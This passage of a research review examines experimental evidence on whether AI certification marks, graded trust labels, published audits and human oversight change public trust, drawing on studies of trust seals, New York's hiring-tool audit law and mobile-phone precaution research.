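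## Do certification marks make people trust an AI system more?

A certification mark covers a whole AI system, not Kim's particular application, so any reassurance it offers depends on whether the certifier tested the right things in advance. Results from experiments on marks for AI conflict more sharply than those on human review. A mark raised trust considerably in some experiments and had no effect in others, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

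### Experiments in which trust rose

The earliest of these experiments comes from Switzerland. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about the Digital Trust Label. This is a real mark for digital services, developed by a non-profit foundation called the Swiss Digital Initiative. Auditors check a service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. One criterion is that the service encrypts data in transit.

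Each survey respondent chose one high-stakes AI system (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes system (choosing music, planning a route or comparing prices). They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the mark, and then rated them again, knowing that each had earned it.

| Average rating (0 to 100) | Without the mark | With the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
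| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four increases are statistically significant. Scharowski and colleagues describe them as small to medium, with Hedges' *g* between 0.27 and 0.51. This measure compares the average increase with how much the increase varied from person to person. In studies where each group sees a different version, researchers usually compare the difference between groups with how much trust itself varies from person to person. Measured that way, trust rose by about 0.3 standard deviations at high stakes and slightly less at low stakes.

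The method probably inflated even this result. Between the two ratings, respondents judged how important the mark's criteria were and said whether they would be more likely to accept a decision from an AI system that had the mark. The 71% who said they would may then have felt obliged to give a higher second rating. The foundation behind the mark also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, although the researchers report that they designed and analysed the study independently.

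The interviews suggest why the increase was not larger. The mark covered people's worries about their data well, but some interviewees noticed that it gave no information about how often the AI was right, and some feared it could therefore encourage "blind trust". Only two of the 12 interviewees understood "fair user interaction", one of the mark's four headings, as the certifier intended. In the survey, 55% agreed that the mark addressed their concerns about AI.

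In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided the before-and-after problem by comparing different groups of people. In their first two experiments, participants imagined applying to a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a certification mark with a short explanation, and others saw no mark. The second experiment added a more detailed mark that listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by a European Commission expert group.

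A third experiment tested the detailed mark on a sample chosen to resemble the UK population. Participants read that a foundation had awarded the mark after an expert panel checked the system against the Commission group's criteria.

De Almeida and colleagues call their two main measures cognitive and affective trust. The table uses the terms for perceived trustworthiness instead, because the questions ask how competent the system is and whether it is honest and cares about the user.

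| Increase with the mark (points on a seven-point scale) | Ability | Benevolence and integrity | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (128 people), simple mark | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Second experiment (232 people), simple mark | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| Second experiment, detailed mark | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| Third experiment (846 people), detailed mark | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

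The second experiment's result is hard to believe. The experiment used the same simple mark, imaginary system and recruitment method (social media and direct messages) as the first, yet the effect on perceived ability was more than twice as large, equal to a third of the scale. De Almeida and colleagues don't explain the difference. The third experiment is more reliable because its sample was larger and more representative. In it, perceived ability rose by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, still roughly twice the increase in trust in the Swiss survey.

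Some of that may come from the wording of the instructions. Everyone in the third experiment read that a mark shows a system meets the criteria "to be considered trustworthy", and then answered questions about how trustworthy the system was. The researchers did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the mark.

The comparison group in the third experiment also read that the system had not received a certification label. A bank without a mark would be unlikely to mention this in its letter to Kim. Reading it may have lowered the comparison group's ratings and made the mark look more effective. That can't be the whole explanation, because ratings also rose in the first two experiments, where the comparison group saw no mark and no statement about one.

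### What happens to systems without a mark

Each of the 846 participants in the third experiment rated two systems in turn. Some rated AI for job applications and AI for university admissions, while others rated AI that recommends music and AI that recommends television series. For half of the participants, the first system had a certification mark and the second did not, and for the rest, neither system had one.

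People who had just seen a marked system thought less of a second, unmarked one. They rated its ability at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no mark, and their intention to use it was 0.29 points lower (3.03 compared with 3.32). Their ratings of its benevolence and integrity were also lower, but by less, and those differences were not statistically significant. Both groups read that the second system had no certificate, so the difference must come from having seen a certified one first.

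These effects are small, at a little over 0.2 standard deviations, but they could apply to many systems. As a rough illustration, suppose a mark raises the perceived ability of every system that carries one by 0.79 points and lowers that of every other system by 0.29 points. If one system in five had a mark, average perceived ability would fall slightly, by 0.07 points. It would rise only if more than about 27% of systems had one. This calculation assumes that a difference measured a minute after people saw a single mark would last and would apply to the whole market, which nobody has tested.

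De Almeida and colleagues point out that slow or biased certification would make matters worse. A small company waiting for an audit could lose customers to a certified competitor even if its system is just as good. Customers cannot tell whether an unmarked system failed the audit, is waiting for one or never applied.

### Experiments in which trust barely moved

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that trust seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, except among participants who trusted the institution issuing the seal, whose trust rose. This is expected, because a seal can only pass on confidence that people already have in the certifier. However, participants held their opinions of the institution before the study, and those who trusted it may have differed from the others in further ways that make a seal more persuasive.

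Wischnewski and colleagues also asked what people expected from such seals. People most wanted verification seals, which were also the kind they understood least.

Formal verification mathematically proves that a system has a certain property. Ordinary testing tries a limited number of cases, which may not resemble the next real customer, while a proof covers every possible input. For an AI financial adviser *f*, the rule might be that every cautious client *x* gets a low-risk portfolio, written as RiskAverse(*x*) → LowRisk(*f*(*x*)). Engineers translate the system and the rule into a logical formula, and a program called a solver either confirms that the rule holds for all inputs or finds a client for whom it fails.

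The guarantee extends only to the rule. An adviser that always gives cautious clients a low-risk portfolio could still choose bad investments.

Tausch and colleagues compared such a proof with an ordinary certificate in the financial advice experiment mentioned earlier. The 520 participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest. One group had an AI adviser called FinBot, with no information about its quality. A second group had FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars. A third read that mathematical methods had proved that FinBot worked correctly, and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

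| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formal proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

People trusted the certified and proven versions slightly less than the one without assurance, although these differences could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the certificate could plausibly have raised trust by at most 0.13 standard deviations. The effects in the Swiss survey and in the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues were larger than that, so the results really do conflict.

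The sums invested are harder to interpret. The median was €15,000 higher with a proof than without any assurance, and Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people realising it. But the averages differed by only about €4,300, and the sums varied so widely that the true difference could be anywhere from €3,000 less to €12,000 more with a proof. People also tend to type round numbers, so a few different choices can change the median a lot. Neither of the researchers' two tests found a significant difference among the three AI advisers, so there may be no effect for unconscious influence to explain.

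The proof did make people more confident that they knew how the adviser worked and what its limits were. Their confidence rose from 2.95 on a five-point scale with no assurance to 3.30 with the proof. Tausch and colleagues did not test whether these participants understood anything better. The materials explained formal verification only briefly, so some of this confidence may have been mistaken.

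Participants did pay attention to the story. Those who later learned that their imaginary investments had made money trusted the adviser far more than those who learned that theirs had lost money.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, tested only the effect of wording. Their 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then considered AI systems that help drivers plan a route, park and steer. The choice of word made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI when things went wrong, how confident they would feel using it, or whether they intended to use it. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked directly about trusting the AI to act in their interest.

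Two of the eight questions about accepting the technology did show a difference. People who read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to think it would be easy to learn to use and that it cared about their well-being. The first result only just reached statistical significance and might well disappear if the study were repeated. The second is easily explained by the guidelines, which said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms.

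This experiment had no certifier and no group without a label, though it is sometimes grouped with the studies of seals. It suggests that a company gains little by calling its AI trustworthy instead of reliable. Having an independent body confirm the description might have a different effect.

### Grades instead of a pass

An ordinary certification mark is either present or absent. It can show people which systems passed an audit but not which ones failed, since a system without a mark may never have been audited. A graded label, like the energy label on a fridge, can show both.

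Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that rated each product's data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Trust rose and anxiety fell with each better grade. Worded labels produced somewhat more trust than traffic-light labels, but people would pay more for a better grade when it was shown as a traffic light.

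That experiment showed products only as icons. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, repeated it with 100 people, using more realistic advertisements that had pictures, invented brands and slogans. The traffic light now showed how well a product met the European Commission group's seven requirements overall. People trusted and accepted products with better grades more, were more inclined to use them again, and would pay more for them. The slogans had no effect. The grades did not change what people thought of the brands, so a red light may hurt a product without hurting its brand, at least after a single viewing.

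In both experiments, people rated unlabelled products about the same as products with the middle grade. Compared with no label, a green light therefore raised trust and a red light lowered it. An ordinary seal can directly raise trust in a product, but it can't directly lower it.

Pfeuffer considers the middle rating for unlabelled products a bias, since people had no grounds for it. This is a little harsh on the participants in the 2026 experiment, who saw equal numbers of red, yellow and green labels, so the middle was a sensible guess. It would be a worse guess in a shop where companies could choose whether to show their grade.

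Suppose 30 of 100 products would be graded green, 40 yellow and 30 red. If all the green products, half the yellow and none of the red display their grade, 30 of the 50 unlabelled products are red. Customers who assume that unlabelled products are average will overrate most of them, and a company with a red grade does best by hiding it. This is a good reason to make graded labels compulsory, as Pfeuffer recommends.

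A grade also has to measure what the customer cares about. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom develop or use AI at work, and showed them sample labels for two image recognition systems. The system graded A overall recognised 63% of images correctly and the one graded C recognised 81%, but the A system was faster and used far less electricity. Someone who wanted accurate results and looked only at the letter would have picked the wrong system. The label also gave the separate figures, but these would have prevented the mistake only for people who read them.

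In the 2026 experiment, both good and bad grades had a stronger effect on people who generally trusted AI more or rated their own knowledge of AI more highly. The grades had less effect on the people one might most want to help, those with the least confidence in AI or in their own understanding of it. Pfeuffer warns that this weaker response could partly reflect the limits of the scale, since people who already give a product the lowest rating can't go lower when they see a red light.

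Pfeuffer paired the grades with the products at random, so these experiments can't show whether labels help people choose better AI. They show that people follow the grade, which would help only if the grade were accurate.

### What could explain the split

People notice a mark more when they see the same system with and without it, which may have strengthened its effect in the Swiss survey and in Pfeuffer's experiments. But this can't explain the whole split in results, because ratings also rose in the first two experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, where each person saw only one version. Nobody seems to have tested the same mark both ways, so we don't know how much the comparison adds.

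Studies differ on whether certification marks work better when the stakes are high. Scharowski and colleagues found that with a mark, trust rose about 2.5 points more at high stakes than at low stakes. Willingness to use AI rose from 36 to 64 for hiring, but only from 75 to 80 for comparing prices. Ratings of the low-stakes systems had less room to rise, though, and participants had chosen which systems to rate. De Almeida and colleagues assigned the stakes at random and found no difference in how well the mark worked.

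These findings conflict less than they seem to. A difference of 2.5 points out of 100 corresponds to about 0.15 on a seven-point scale, too small for even the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues to rule out. Stakes may matter slightly, but they don't explain why the certificate failed in Tausch and colleagues' experiment, where people were deciding what to do with €100,000. Tausch and colleagues suspect that the decision felt unimportant because the money was imaginary, but the job applications in the other experiments were imaginary too.

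Another explanation is that people already trusted the systems too much for a mark to help. According to Tausch and colleagues, Wischnewski and colleagues give this as one reason for their own result, based on the trust tipping point described earlier. The starting scores offer little support for it. Without a mark, the AI adviser scored 54% of the way up the trust scale, and the systems in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues scored about the same on the ability scale. Ratings of low-stakes systems in Switzerland started at 67 out of 100 and still rose with a mark. The scales differ, so this is only a rough comparison. A proper test would vary both the quality of an AI system and whether it has a mark.

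Familiarity with the mark may have mattered for shopping websites, but it does not seem to explain the results for AI. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which seals did not raise trust in online shops and a 2016 study in which they worked well, depending on the customers' country or culture. In AI research, Tausch and colleagues chose TÜV because Germans know it, and its certificate had no effect. De Almeida and colleagues used a mark that nobody could have seen before, and ratings rose, even though most people in their first two experiments also lived in Germany. Familiarity could still help if everything else were equal, but no experiment has varied it on its own.

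Differences in the outcomes measured don't explain the split either. In Tausch and colleagues' experiment, the certificate changed neither trust nor investment, which counts against the idea that marks change what people say but not what they do. The investments were hypothetical, as were the plans to use the systems in the other studies. None of these experiments measured whether people used a real AI system more because it had a mark.

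The explanations that came with the marks may matter more than any of this. De Almeida and colleagues' participants learned that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues' participants learned that TÜV had checked that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but also that this did not ensure that it worked correctly. The description of the proof included a similar warning that it did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. Participants could reasonably have concluded that neither assurance was enough to show whether FinBot would handle an inheritance well.

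An experiment supports part of this explanation, that people respond to what they learn about a mark. In de Almeida and colleagues' second study, the mark that listed the seven requirements raised perceived ability by 0.55 points more than the simple mark, and perceived benevolence and integrity by 0.41 points more. Participants' intention to use the system also rose slightly more with the detailed mark, by 2.46 points compared with 2.21.

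The effect of the warning is still a guess. Researchers could test it cheaply by showing the TÜV certificate to two groups and leaving out the final sentence for one of them. If trust rose only in the group that didn't see the sentence, certifiers would have to choose between increasing trust and including a true statement that customers need when deciding how much to invest.

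## Does it matter who audits or certifies, and what is published?

Suppose an outside firm audits the lending system at Kim's bank. In its letter to Kim, the bank could say only that an audit took place, name the auditor, or link to the auditor's findings.

Knowing that an audit took place gives Kim a little evidence about the bank, because it let outsiders look at its system. It gives Kim hardly any evidence about the system itself, because a bank can commission an audit and not publish a bad result. The auditor's name helps if Kim knows how strict that auditor is. Only the findings are direct evidence of how well the system works, and they can range from the word "passed" to a table of error rates.

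The earlier example of 1,000 invented AI systems shows how much these details can matter. In that example, 700 systems are reliable, with 2% errors, and 300 are unreliable, with 20% errors. Suppose a strict auditor examines half of each group and passes 90% of the reliable systems and 10% of the unreliable ones, while a lax auditor examines the rest and passes them all.

| What Kim learns | Chance the system is reliable | Expected errors |
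|---|---|---|
| An audit took place | 0.70 | 7.4% |
| The system passed, auditor not named | 0.80 | 5.6% |
| The system passed the lax audit | 0.70 | 7.4% |
| The system passed the strict audit | 0.95 | 2.8% |

An auditor's name is useful only to someone who knows the auditors' reputations, and Kim probably doesn't. Companies often choose their own auditors, and a company with a bad system has a reason to choose a lax auditor, so a pass from an unnamed auditor would mean even less than it does in the table.

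### Who issues the certificate

Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, ran two conjoint experiments with 203 people in Germany to find out which features of a certificate make an AI system seem trustworthy. Which organisation issued the certificate mattered most. How often the certifier repeated the check and which criteria it used mattered moderately. A code of conduct or self-certification by the company made hardly any difference.

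The certificate's coverage also mattered, but differently for high-risk and low-risk uses. For high-risk uses, people found a certificate for the AI application itself more convincing than one for the development process or the company's overall management of AI. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the company's management of AI seemed to work best. Perhaps people facing a serious decision want to know about the system that will make it, while people choosing a music service are content to know that the company is careful. If so, we would expect Kim to care more about a certificate for the lending system than one for the bank's management of AI.

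As in other conjoint experiments, these results depend on the options offered. The certifier might matter much less if people were choosing between two respected regulators.

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, surveyed 404 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. They asked each participant about only one kind of certifier, so nobody compared certifiers side by side. Participants considered eight uses of AI, such as setting mortgage prices and reading medical scans, and rated how far they would approve if that certifier were responsible.

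| Certifier | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Participants approved of the government as a certifier significantly more than they approved of commercial certifiers or companies certifying themselves, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Approval of the non-governmental organisation did not differ reliably from approval of any of the others. When Blösser and Weihrauch combined the groups, the two non-profit certifiers scored 4.63 and the two for-profit ones 4.18. They chose the UK partly because its citizens trust their government unusually little by European standards, so the preference for government might be stronger elsewhere.

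The government's advantage as a certifier appeared in health and public safety. In finance (mortgages and insurance), approval did not differ reliably between certifiers, so Kim's bank might gain little by choosing a public body over a commercial one. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people prefer the government where it already does most of the regulating.

People in the British study approved of self-certification as much as of certification by a commercial third party, which is surprising because self-certification did so badly in the German study. Each person read about only one certifier, and everyone was told that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards, so many may not have considered that the company would be assessing its own AI. In a pilot study, 302 people rated all the certifiers and showed a clearer preference for the non-profit ones. The pilot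 also used real companies as examples and had a less balanced sample, so seeing all the certifiers may not be the only reason for the clearer preference.

Approving of a certifier is also different from trusting the system it certifies. In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues measured trust in an AI system that chooses online advertisements. They showed 350 British participants advertisements, some with a statement that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had certified the AI. Others carried the company's own promise to respect people's privacy and not pass on their data. The type of assurance made no reliable difference to trust.

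Trust was higher when the certification statement came with a short reason for showing the advertisement, such as the person's earlier searches. But every advertisement had an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the regulator's certificate was better than no explanation. People may also care less about who checks an advertising system than about who checks a bank.

In Wischnewski and colleagues' study, seals raised trust only among people who trusted the issuer, but distrust of issuers may be common. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* reports that half of the 16 people Fischer and colleagues interviewed about AI labels doubted that an issuer would be objective. They feared the kind of bribery or manipulation that had discredited other seals, and none of them could name an obvious authority to issue the labels.

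### What experts and lay people expect

Experts and lay people seem to agree on who should certify AI but not on how. *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a 2026 study, interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, according to OwnYourAI's summary. Both groups preferred independent organisations and worried that private companies would have conflicts of interest. Government agencies were also popular, but only one lay participant supported private certifiers.

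The lay users were more positive about certification than the experts and saw it as a clear sign that they could trust a system. The experts thought this depended on how rigorous the process was. Both views could be reasonable, because an expert can ask what a certifier tested and understand the answer, while most lay users have to decide whether to believe the certifier.

The groups also disagreed about when to repeat the checks. Lay users favoured an annual review, as with a car inspection, while experts wanted a new check when the system changed. If a company updates its system every month, an annual review examines only one of the 12 versions that people use that year, but all 12 would carry the same mark. Checking every update would solve this but could be expensive, especially for small companies.

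Experts suggested preventing fake certificates with technical measures such as digital labels and cryptography, while lay users wanted strict laws and penalties. For high-risk AI, both groups wanted mandatory certification and tests in realistic conditions. The experts also thought certifiers of medical AI should assess how well the doctor and the system perform together. A certificate for the software alone could mislead patients if doctors tend to accept the software's mistakes.

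Thirty interviews can identify people's reasons but can't show how common those reasons are. The interviews covered certification in general and did not test whether a scheme designed for lay users would make those users trust AI more.

### What happens when people hear about an audit

Few experiments have measured how people react when told that an AI system has been audited. Results on certification marks can't substitute for such experiments, because an audited system may not have passed.

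The largest relevant experiment measured fairness rather than trust. *Who Made That Decision and Why?* (Shulner-Tal et al., 2024) analysed answers that 3,068 Americans gave in May 2023. Each participant read about one job candidate and a recommendation from either an AI system or a human expert on whether to hire that person. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw one of five, including a favourable audit result, statistics about how the system treats various groups of candidates, and a description of what would have changed the recommendation.

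In one analysis, the audit result made the AI's recommendations seem fairer than no explanation did, and it helped about as much as describing what would have changed the outcome. A stricter analysis, which corrected for the number of comparisons, found no reliable difference between the audit result and no explanation. The audit result made no reliable difference to how fair a human's recommendations seemed in either analysis.

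The group statistics did worse than the audit result in both analyses of the AI's recommendations. Published audits may consist mostly of such statistics. Readers may find "the system met the fairness requirements" more reassuring than the statistics behind it, although the statistics are better evidence.

All of this may do little for someone in Kim's position. Shulner-Tal and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, from 2022, in which explanations had a negligible effect on perceived fairness when the outcome was bad for the candidate.

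The Page Center's *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI* found that when a job advertisement discussed bias in hiring, a policy of sharing information about AI with candidates increased trust in the company more than a third-party audit did. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' conjoint experiment, in which job seekers valued an explanation almost twice as much as an independent audit for bias.

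Accountants have studied a similar problem for longer. They distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires fairly thorough checks, from limited assurance, which involves less work and supports a weaker conclusion. *Managing Expectations* (2025) describes an experiment on companies' sustainability reports with experienced auditors and with MBA students playing ordinary investors. The students could tell the two levels apart, but by the auditors' standards, their confidence differed too little between the two.

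If people read AI audits the way business students read audits of sustainability reports, a quick audit could earn almost as much trust as a thorough one while costing the company much less. That is only a guess, because sustainability reports differ from AI systems and business students know more about audits than most people.

### When the findings are bad

An audit that finds bias could lower trust even among people the bias favours. In *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (2021), participants considered an app that encourages better financial decisions but serves one gender worse than the other. The bias reduced their trust in the app and their willingness to use it, and trust fell as much among participants the bias favoured as among those it harmed.

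But people do not always react to bias in this way. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that directly used a protected characteristic with models that used a detail closely linked to one. Disclosing the direct bias generally had no effect on trust. Fully disclosing the indirect bias, with explanations, often made people less confident in the system and more wary of it. This may be because people can spot direct bias without being told about it, but not indirect bias.

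These experiments tested reactions to bias, not to an auditor's report of it. A bank that publishes a bad finding might earn some credit for honesty, particularly if it fixes the fault. Researchers could test this by showing people a clean report, a report of a fault, and a report of a fault that the bank has since fixed, but nobody appears to have done so for AI. If the repaired system earned less trust than a system with no published audit, companies would have a strong reason to keep their audits private.

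Neither the results nor the methods of most algorithm audits are published, often because the client insists on confidentiality, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that when a system is thoroughly audited before release, the company often fixes the problems before the public hears of them.

Audits that become famous are more likely than others to have found something wrong. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's was wrong for about 35% of dark-skinned women and 1% of light-skinned men. Someone who knows about audits only from news stories could reasonably associate them with scandal, even if most audits lead to repairs that get no publicity.

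### Publishing audits in New York

A legal duty to publish audits should make the available ones more representative. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for race and gender bias every year and to post the report. Employers must also tell applicants about the tool in the job listing.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 and notices from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because many may not have used a tool it covers. But an applicant who finds no report can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool or is ignoring the law.

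*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the published reports as statistics on how different sex and racial groups fare in hiring. Suppose a tool approves 40% of male applicants and 36% of female applicants. The women's rate is 90% of the men's, which might look reassuring, though a tool that picked applicants at random would probably look even better because it would approve men and women at almost the same rate.

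As the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) points out, these audits don't examine whether a tool works as advertised or accurately measures the abilities a job requires. Employers also don't always know applicants' race or sex, so the statistics may leave many people out. An applicant who reads only that an independent auditor examined the tool could easily think the audit covered more than it did.

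Researchers don't seem to have tested how applicants react to the actual reports. So few reports are available that the law is unlikely to have had much effect on trust among applicants in general.

### New auditors for American AI companies

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to form internal safety teams by that date and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

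*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs' pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The commitments it lists do not include publishing the auditors' findings. At the start of 2027, the public may therefore know only that each company has hired an auditor, and perhaps which one.

The evidence gives little reason to expect this news to raise trust much. In a 2025 Pew survey cited in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. People who doubt the companies may also doubt auditors the companies choose and pay. The British study suggests that people would approve more of a government or non-profit auditor than a commercial one, although Americans may feel differently about their government.

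If the companies publish findings, a report of a serious fault would probably lower trust, even among people the fault doesn't affect. The effect of a good report is harder to predict. The hiring experiment suggests that a favourable audit might make an AI system seem somewhat fairer, but the experiment concerned recommendations about a single job candidate, whereas an audit of a general-purpose model might cover dangers that most users never encounter, such as help with cyberattacks.

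Even a large change in public trust during 2027 would be hard to attribute to the auditors, because new products, accidents and laws will also affect opinion. If some of the six companies publish their findings and others don't, surveys that ask about each company separately before and after publication could provide better evidence.

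## Do people read oversight as a sign that the system is unreliable?

When Kim learns that a loan officer reviewed the refusal, Kim might trust the bank no more than before. That would not show an alarm effect, because Kim may doubt that the officer did anything useful. To show an alarm effect, researchers need to find that people who are told about oversight expect more mistakes from the AI system itself than people who aren't told do.

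Even a fall in trust does not show that people read oversight as a sign of unreliable software. Kim could trust the bank less because the officer might be prejudiced, or because another employee has now read Kim's payslips, and still think the software is excellent. Trust can also rise despite new doubts about the software, if faith in the officer outweighs them.

In studies of AI, participants rarely rate the software separately from the decision made under human oversight. The best-known evidence that safeguards can alarm people comes from research on mobile phones.

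### Precautions against mobile phone radiation

In the early 2000s, several European governments considered precautions against the electromagnetic fields that mobile phones and their masts emit. Research had not shown that the fields were harmful, but officials hoped precautions would reassure people who feared the fields. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested whether precautions did reassure people.

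In the first experiment, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria read that people were debating the risks and that an international commission considered the existing limits adequate. One group read nothing about precautions. The others also read about one of these:

- The commission recommended keeping exposure from phones as low as possible.
- Many local communities demanded that companies keep masts away from schools and hospitals.
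- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods.

People who read about a precaution felt more threatened by electrosmog, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance for the commission's recommendation. The effect was modest. By a rough calculation, which text people read accounted for about 5% of the variation in how threatened they felt.

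In the second experiment, with 84 people, some participants read about a different precaution, that many local authorities wanted residents to help choose sites for masts. Their trust that the public's health was protected was about half a standard deviation lower, but they did not feel significantly more threatened. Because the sample was so small, the true fall in trust could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth of a standard deviation to nearly a whole one.

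In both experiments, half of the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, but this had no significant effect. Perhaps, as signalling theory would suggest, people learn more from what authorities and communities do or demand than from an open statement of doubt. Wiedemann and Schütz offer the simpler explanation that the sentence about doubt was too weak.

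We can learn only a limited amount about AI oversight from these experiments because none of the texts described a protection in force where the participants lived. Someone in Innsbruck who learns that Switzerland has tightened its limits could reasonably worry that Austria hasn't, and the communities' demands show that other people are frightened. Telling Kim that an officer has already checked the file, by contrast, describes a protection already in use.

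The precautions also came straight after a statement that existing limits were adequate, which may have seemed contradictory. Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018), in *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, explain that people might resolve such a contradiction by deciding that the limits are unsafe. A bank could create the same problem by praising its system's accuracy and then announcing that staff check every result.

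### Later experiments on phones

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (2006), Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues studied 639 people at two Swiss universities and again found signs that precautions increased concern, while trust in public health protection did not rise.

*When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013), a much larger study of 3,902 students in nine countries, gave the idea only partial support. Results differed between countries, and the effects were weaker and less often significant than the researchers had expected. But the study found no support for the hope that precautions would reduce concern.

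In *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2019) combined the evidence and found that information about precautions made phones and masts seem slightly riskier (Hedges' *g* = 0.16 for phones and 0.17 for masts). For masts, this means that a randomly chosen person who had read about precautions would see more risk than one who hadn't about 55% of the time. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025) report in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* that the effects on trust were inconsistent. In their own experiment with 1,448 people in Germany and Greece, precautions increased only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany.

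The newest of these experiments is also the most useful for studying AI oversight. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) asked 2,169 people in the same two countries how dangerous phones would be if they took no precautions, and how dangerous if they kept calls short and used a headset. For Kim's loan, the equivalent would be asking separately about the software without a reviewer and with one.

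One group read basic information about phones and health. A second group also read about how to reduce their exposure, and a third read all of this plus an explanation of what "precaution" means.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Basic text | With precautions | With precautions explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger if people take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
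| Danger if people take precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation protection authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |

Reading about precautions made unprotected phone use seem significantly more dangerous, but had no significant effect on how dangerous protected use seemed, on worry or on trust. The sample was large enough that, by a rough calculation, the precautions could plausibly have lowered trust by 0.16 points at most. People can therefore see an unprotected technology as more dangerous without losing trust in those responsible for safety. Researchers who measured only trust would have missed the increase in perceived danger.

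The longer explanation was meant to reassure people by making the advice seem less contradictory, but the group that read it was significantly more worried than the group that read the basic text. The extra reading may have made people think harder about the subject, or they may have assumed that a long explanation meant a serious problem. Boehmert and colleagues (2018) mention an earlier study in which brochures tended to increase perceived risk whether or not they discussed precautions. Some of the apparent alarm may therefore come from reading more about a possible danger, whatever the text says about protection.

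The 2026 experiment tested precautions that people could take themselves, whereas many earlier ones tested precautions taken by institutions. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues suggest that advice people can act on makes them feel in control, while institutional precautions may make them feel dependent on other people's decisions. They did not compare the two directly. Kim's loan officer is an institutional precaution, so the 2026 result may understate how much oversight of AI alarms people.

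Kim also has a better reason for alarm than phone users do. Researchers publish their findings on phones, so an authority that recommends precautions may know little that the public couldn't find out, whereas a bank has private records of its system's mistakes. On the other hand, the officer might correct a mistake in Kim's own file, which is a clearer benefit than protection from a hazard that may not exist.

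Precautions that increase people's concern in a questionnaire may not make them feel any worse in daily life. In Boehmert and colleagues' 2018 experiment, 137 people sat in front of what they thought was a working Wi-Fi device. Those who had read about precautions did not report more symptoms than the others.

### Attendants on driverless buses

Many automated buses carry a person whose job is to take control if something goes wrong, and passengers can watch that person work.

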